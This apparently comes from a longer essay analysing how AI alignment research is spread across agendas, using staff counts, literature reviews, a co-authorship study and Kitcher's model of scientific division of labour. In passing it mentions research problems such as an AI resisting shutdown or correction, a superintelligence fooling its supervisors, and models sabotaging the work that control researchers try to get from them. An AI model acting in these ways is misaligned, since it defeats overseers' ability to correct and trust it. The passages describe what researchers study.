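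We can't tell from these annual reviews whether the number of agendas is rising. They cited about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. According to *Methodology*, a page that accompanies the latest review, the field grows by around 20 percent a year. At that rate, 300 links would have grown only to 360, so most of the increase in 2025 probably came from the reviewers searching more thoroughly. The reviewers also changed their categories, and they mostly find work that is far enough along for a paper, so they probably miss some early theoretical work.

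*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025) counts staff at organizations instead. The active technical organizations in its list add up to the following totals.

| Category | Full-time staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 14% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
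| Security | 21 | 3% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1% |
| Theoretical research (ARC) | 4 | 1% |
| Nine other categories | 48 | 8% |
| Total | 604 | 100% |

These figures are rough. McAleese put all 40 of the people he counted at Anthropic under interpretability, although Arb Research lists thirteen safety teams there and only one is the interpretability team. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that the center had 18 technical researchers, not 10, and said the list left out many academics and Chinese groups. McAleese and Arb Research also define the field differently. Arb Research counts almost as many people in iterative alignment alone as McAleese counts in all of technical safety, presumably because it includes the teams that train companies' products. But even if McAleese missed half of the people in agent foundations, their share would be below 3 percent.

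The results differ again when alignment is defined more broadly. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) sorted 497 papers on alignment into 206 purely technical papers and 291 sociotechnical ones, which also dealt with the people and institutions around an AI system. The researchers discussed most in this history mainly did purely technical work.

### Growth and shrinking shares

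An agenda's share can fall while the number of people working on it rises. McAleese estimates that the number of people working on technical safety grew from 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, while the number working on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work grew from 100 to about 500. Technical research's share of the field therefore fell from 75 to 55 percent, even though its workforce doubled.

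Agent foundations seems to have lost people as well as its share of the field. McAleese's list includes ten technical researchers at MIRI but marks the group as closed in 2024, the year MIRI announced its shift to policy and public communication. With the MIRI researchers, agent foundations would have had 18 people instead of 8. Two new groups, Dovetail and Orthogonal, had opened in 2022 and 2023, but they had only six people between them.

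Whether this counts as narrowing depends on the starting point. In 2013, when agent foundations became MIRI's main work, nobody was training language models on human feedback or tracing circuits inside them. The field was tiny and worked on few problems, but it has since added many more, and most researchers now study existing models instead of ideal agents. So the range of problems has probably widened since 2013, even though only about one technical researcher in 75 now works on agent foundations, which was once the central agenda.

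Agendas also cluster around certain problems. For *Orthodox Problems*, another page of the 2025 review, the reviewers took thirteen core problems from a list by the researcher known as davidad and guessed which ones each agenda would help with if it succeeded. They matched 29 agendas to the problem that an AI's goals may generalize badly to new situations, 26 to the risk that a superintelligence could fool its supervisors, and 24 to the difficulty of specifying human values. These three problems account for 62 percent of the matches. Only six agendas address an AI's reasons to resist shutdown or correction, and none addresses the worry that a plan good enough to prevent a catastrophe might be too complicated for people to check. A gap like this may reflect neglect, or it may mean that nobody can see how to start.

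### The divide between safety and ethics

A field can also be narrow because its members seldom work with people who study neighboring problems. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller looked for a divide between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals with harms such as biased decisions. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. The yearly total rose from 510 papers in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. When they sorted the papers by keyword, about 45 percent used only safety terms, 46 percent only ethics terms, and 9.5 percent both.

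They then drew a network of co-authors, in which 83 percent of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. Among pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 17 percent were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with the 21.5 percent expected by chance.

Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between the two sides fragile, because 88 percent of the shortest paths between them run through the best-connected 5 percent of authors. This is much weaker evidence than it seems, because the figure was still 86 percent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. It mostly reflects a few people having a great many co-authors. About half of the authors with at least two papers had also used terms from both sides. The divide looks real but far from complete, and the study doesn't show whether it has grown.

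### Why concentration can be costly

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a scientific community should divide its work when one approach looks better than another. Suppose *n* people working on one approach succeed with probability 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ), and *n* people on another succeed with probability 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ), independently of the first. Each extra person on an approach adds half as much to its chance of success as the one before.

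Ten people who all want to work on the better approach will choose the first, and they will succeed about 60 percent of the time. If three of them move to the second, the first still has a 59.5 percent chance and the second now has a 26 percent chance. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.595)(1 − 0.2625) ≈ 0.70.

All ten people in the group were right about which approach was better. But the tenth person added only 0.06 percentage points to the chance of success, and would have added about 6 points by working alone on the second approach.

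Kitcher argued that ambition can help here. Suppose the people on a successful approach share one prize equally. If all ten work on the first approach, each can expect about 6 percent of a prize, while someone who moves to the second can expect 15 percent. People will keep moving until seven are on the first and three are on the second, when nobody gains by switching.

This works only if the credit goes to those who solve the problem. Nobody has solved alignment, so researchers get credit for papers and useful products, which are often easier to produce on a popular agenda with plenty of colleagues and funding. Disagreement can also spread researchers across approaches. If three of the ten believe, even mistakenly, that the second approach is better, they will work on it without any prize. Differences in philosophical priors may therefore help a field even when many of the priors are wrong.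 An employer or funder who selects for agreement removes some of that benefit.

The example assumes that returns diminish steeply and that the approaches fail independently. If returns do diminish steeply, moving three people to the second approach would lose less than half a percentage point even if that approach were hopeless. But if the tenth person on an approach were as useful as the first, there would be much less reason to divide people between approaches. And if both approaches depend on the same false premise, dividing people between them gives no protection against that error.

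### Do researchers choose the easy problems?

In December 2024 John Wentworth, who works on a mathematical theory of how minds form concepts, compared most alignment researchers to a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. On his account, newcomers begin with the central problems, fail to make progress, and drift toward easier ones. The people who produce results then win grants and train the next newcomers, and none of this requires anyone to be dishonest.

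Arb Research partly supports the claim that the range of problems narrowed. Its summary of the reasoning behind iterative alignment lists hopeful assumptions, including that models won't develop hidden optimizers with aims of their own and that tuning a model to do what we want will also stop it from doing what we don't want. If more than 500 people are working on methods that succeed only when the problem is fairly easy, the field is relying heavily on that being true.

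But research on existing models does not have to assume the easy case. Arb Research classifies reverse engineering, debate between AIs, and AI control as aimed at the worst case. Control researchers, for example, study how to get useful work from a model that is trying to sabotage it. Theorists can also choose problems because they are tractable, by proving what they can about agents that nobody will build. Wentworth's own agenda is one of the small theoretical ones, so he has a stake in the diagnosis being right, though he may have chosen the agenda because he already believed the diagnosis.

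Kosoy largely agreed with Wentworth but thought another cause was that many people concluded any similar approach was doomed when MIRI "essentially declared defeat". She thought MIRI's extreme pessimism also discouraged people, who could reason that if MIRI was right nothing would help, so they might as well assume it was wrong. Kosoy considered the pessimism overconfident, given how poorly people understand AI and agency. She credited MIRI with important progress but blamed it for paying too little attention to earlier research in other fields. She had mostly avoided saying such things while MIRI was paying her, although it never asked her to keep quiet.

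The timing only partly fits her explanation. Open Philanthropy's advisors and most AI researchers were already unenthusiastic about MIRI's work several years before MIRI reported, in December 2020, that its newer research had largely failed. That failure may have discouraged people who were still considering agent foundations, but most of the field had never been convinced. Dovetail and Orthogonal opened after the report, so some people did not conclude from one organization's failure that the whole approach had failed.

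Kosoy's remedy was a community for theorists with its own conferences, training and academic groups. She wanted it to include experiments if they tested theoretical hypotheses. Such a community could protect an unpopular agenda from being diluted, but it could also reproduce the isolation she criticized MIRI for.

### Missing philosophical traditions

Tan Zhi-Xuan, then a doctoral student at MIT, made a different complaint in a 2020 talk. Xuan thought that alignment researchers occupied a small corner of philosophy and shared five tendencies:

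- They expect knowledge to consist of the weights in a neural network, not of symbols that a program manipulates.
- They expect AI to learn from large amounts of data, with little explicit reasoning or planning.
- They treat people as driven by rewards or desires, leaving out commitments and moral principles.
- They equate rationality with maximizing expected utility, though it also includes argument and working out what is worth valuing.
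- They judge actions by outcomes.

Xuan traced the first three largely to the recent success of deep learning, and the last two to economics, computer science and effective altruism. If this is right, Yudkowsky and Christiano could disagree about almost everything in their agendas while sharing premises that a Confucian philosopher would reject. On some Confucian views, for instance, social norms have value in themselves, so an AI that learned only individuals' preferences would miss something important.

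Rohin Shah replied that this would matter most if researchers had to define what is good and build an AI to maximize it. He thought they needed only a general way to make an AI do a specific task as people meant it, which requires fewer philosophical commitments. He also argued that a field as small as alignment was in 2020 should concentrate on the dominant kind of AI. He said that five researchers almost certainly should not diversify, though a million certainly should. Kitcher's model supports concentrating a small field's effort, because the first few people on a good approach are the most valuable. It also implies that Shah's argument weakens as the field grows.

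Xuan answered that understanding what people mean requires social and moral common sense, which might be nearly as hard to specify as the good. Another commenter doubted that old texts from any tradition would solve the technical problems, and thought those problems needed philosophy written for the purpose. The criticism has had some effect since then. Arb Research lists Xuan under two agendas, one for aligning AI with human practices and institutions and one for aligning it with principles that citizens could agree on. It estimates that five people work on the first and five to ten on the second.

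Others have worried more about shared assumptions than about particular traditions. One writer argued that insiders would not take newcomers seriously until they had accepted most of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and some of Yudkowsky's work, and that this made everyone likely to make the same mistakes. Kitcher's independence assumption would fail in that case. Geoffrey Irving replied that he had started working on safety before reading *Superintelligence*, and that he had known about MIRI but disliked its approach. He said his work on numerical algorithms had given him different intuitions, though he then learned a lot from Christiano and others. His case shows that the requirement had exceptions, but he agreed with more of the classic arguments than some of their recent critics did.

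### Programs meant to widen the range

Some organizations have deliberately tried to bring in new approaches. Refine, which Adam Shimi ran at the company Conjecture in 2022, gave a handful of people a few months to develop unusual research agendas. It ran only once. One participant, Tamsin Leake, later founded Orthogonal, which McAleese counts as having one person. One surviving agenda might be a reasonable result for such a small program, but it hardly changed the field's composition.

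PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) recruits researchers from fields like biology, physics and the social sciences. It supported the neuroscientist Adam Shai's work on a theory from physics about how a system that predicts a sequence must keep track of the process producing it. Shai and colleagues found that small language models represent this information in the geometric pattern the theory predicts. Shai then co-founded a research group called Simplex. McAleese's list puts Simplex under interpretability, so counting categories would miss PIBBSS's contribution here, a new theory within a popular agenda.

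The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more money to offer. Its Alignment Project, launched in 2025, funds research in several disciplines, including branches of mathematics and computer science that have had little contact with alignment. AISI's *Learning Theory* invites work on how training shapes what a model does in new situations, a topic close to Christiano's recent interests. Arb Research lists AISI as a funder of Kosoy's agenda and as the funder of research on proving that a safety method would work given unlimited resources. It is too early to tell whether the Alignment Project will create new agendas or mainly enlarge existing ones.

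### Worldview, jobs or faster AI progress?

The available jobs and AI progress seem to explain most of why research concentrated on existing models. In McAleese's data, technical safety grew slowly until about 2020 and quickly afterwards, and non-technical work began growing faster around 2023. GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and ChatGPT at the end of 2022. These systems gave researchers something to experiment on and made the danger easier to take seriously. Companies also need models that follow instructions, so they would pay for iterative alignment whatever their staff believed about intelligence, but they have no comparable commercial reason to employ someone who studies ideal agents.

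Limited compute is a less useful explanation, because mathematics needs very little compute and a shortage should push people toward theory. It may explain why researchers outside the large companies often study small models, but not why so few of them study agent foundations.

Worldview matters more for explaining who stays in a small agenda when the jobs are elsewhere. It may also divide theorists from one another. Abram Demski, quoted by Arb Research, recalls that for a decade research partners tended to drift apart because sooner or later they would have "some deep disagreement in matters of taste". He adds that his circle had recently begun to converge again. If small groups keep splitting over such disagreements, a theoretical field can have many agendas with almost nobody working on each.

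AI progress also can't easily explain the gap between safety and ethics, since researchers on both sides publish at the same conferences and have access to the same models. Different beliefs about which harms matter most could explain it, but so could separate departments and funders. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the two sides' topics overlap so much.

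The Alignment Project may help separate these explanations. If a lack of paid work keeps people out of theory, the project's grants should draw good applicants from mathematics and computer science, and some of them should stay in theory after the grants end. If qualified people turn the money down because they doubt that a theory of intelligence would help, that would be much better evidence that worldview is limiting the range of problems.
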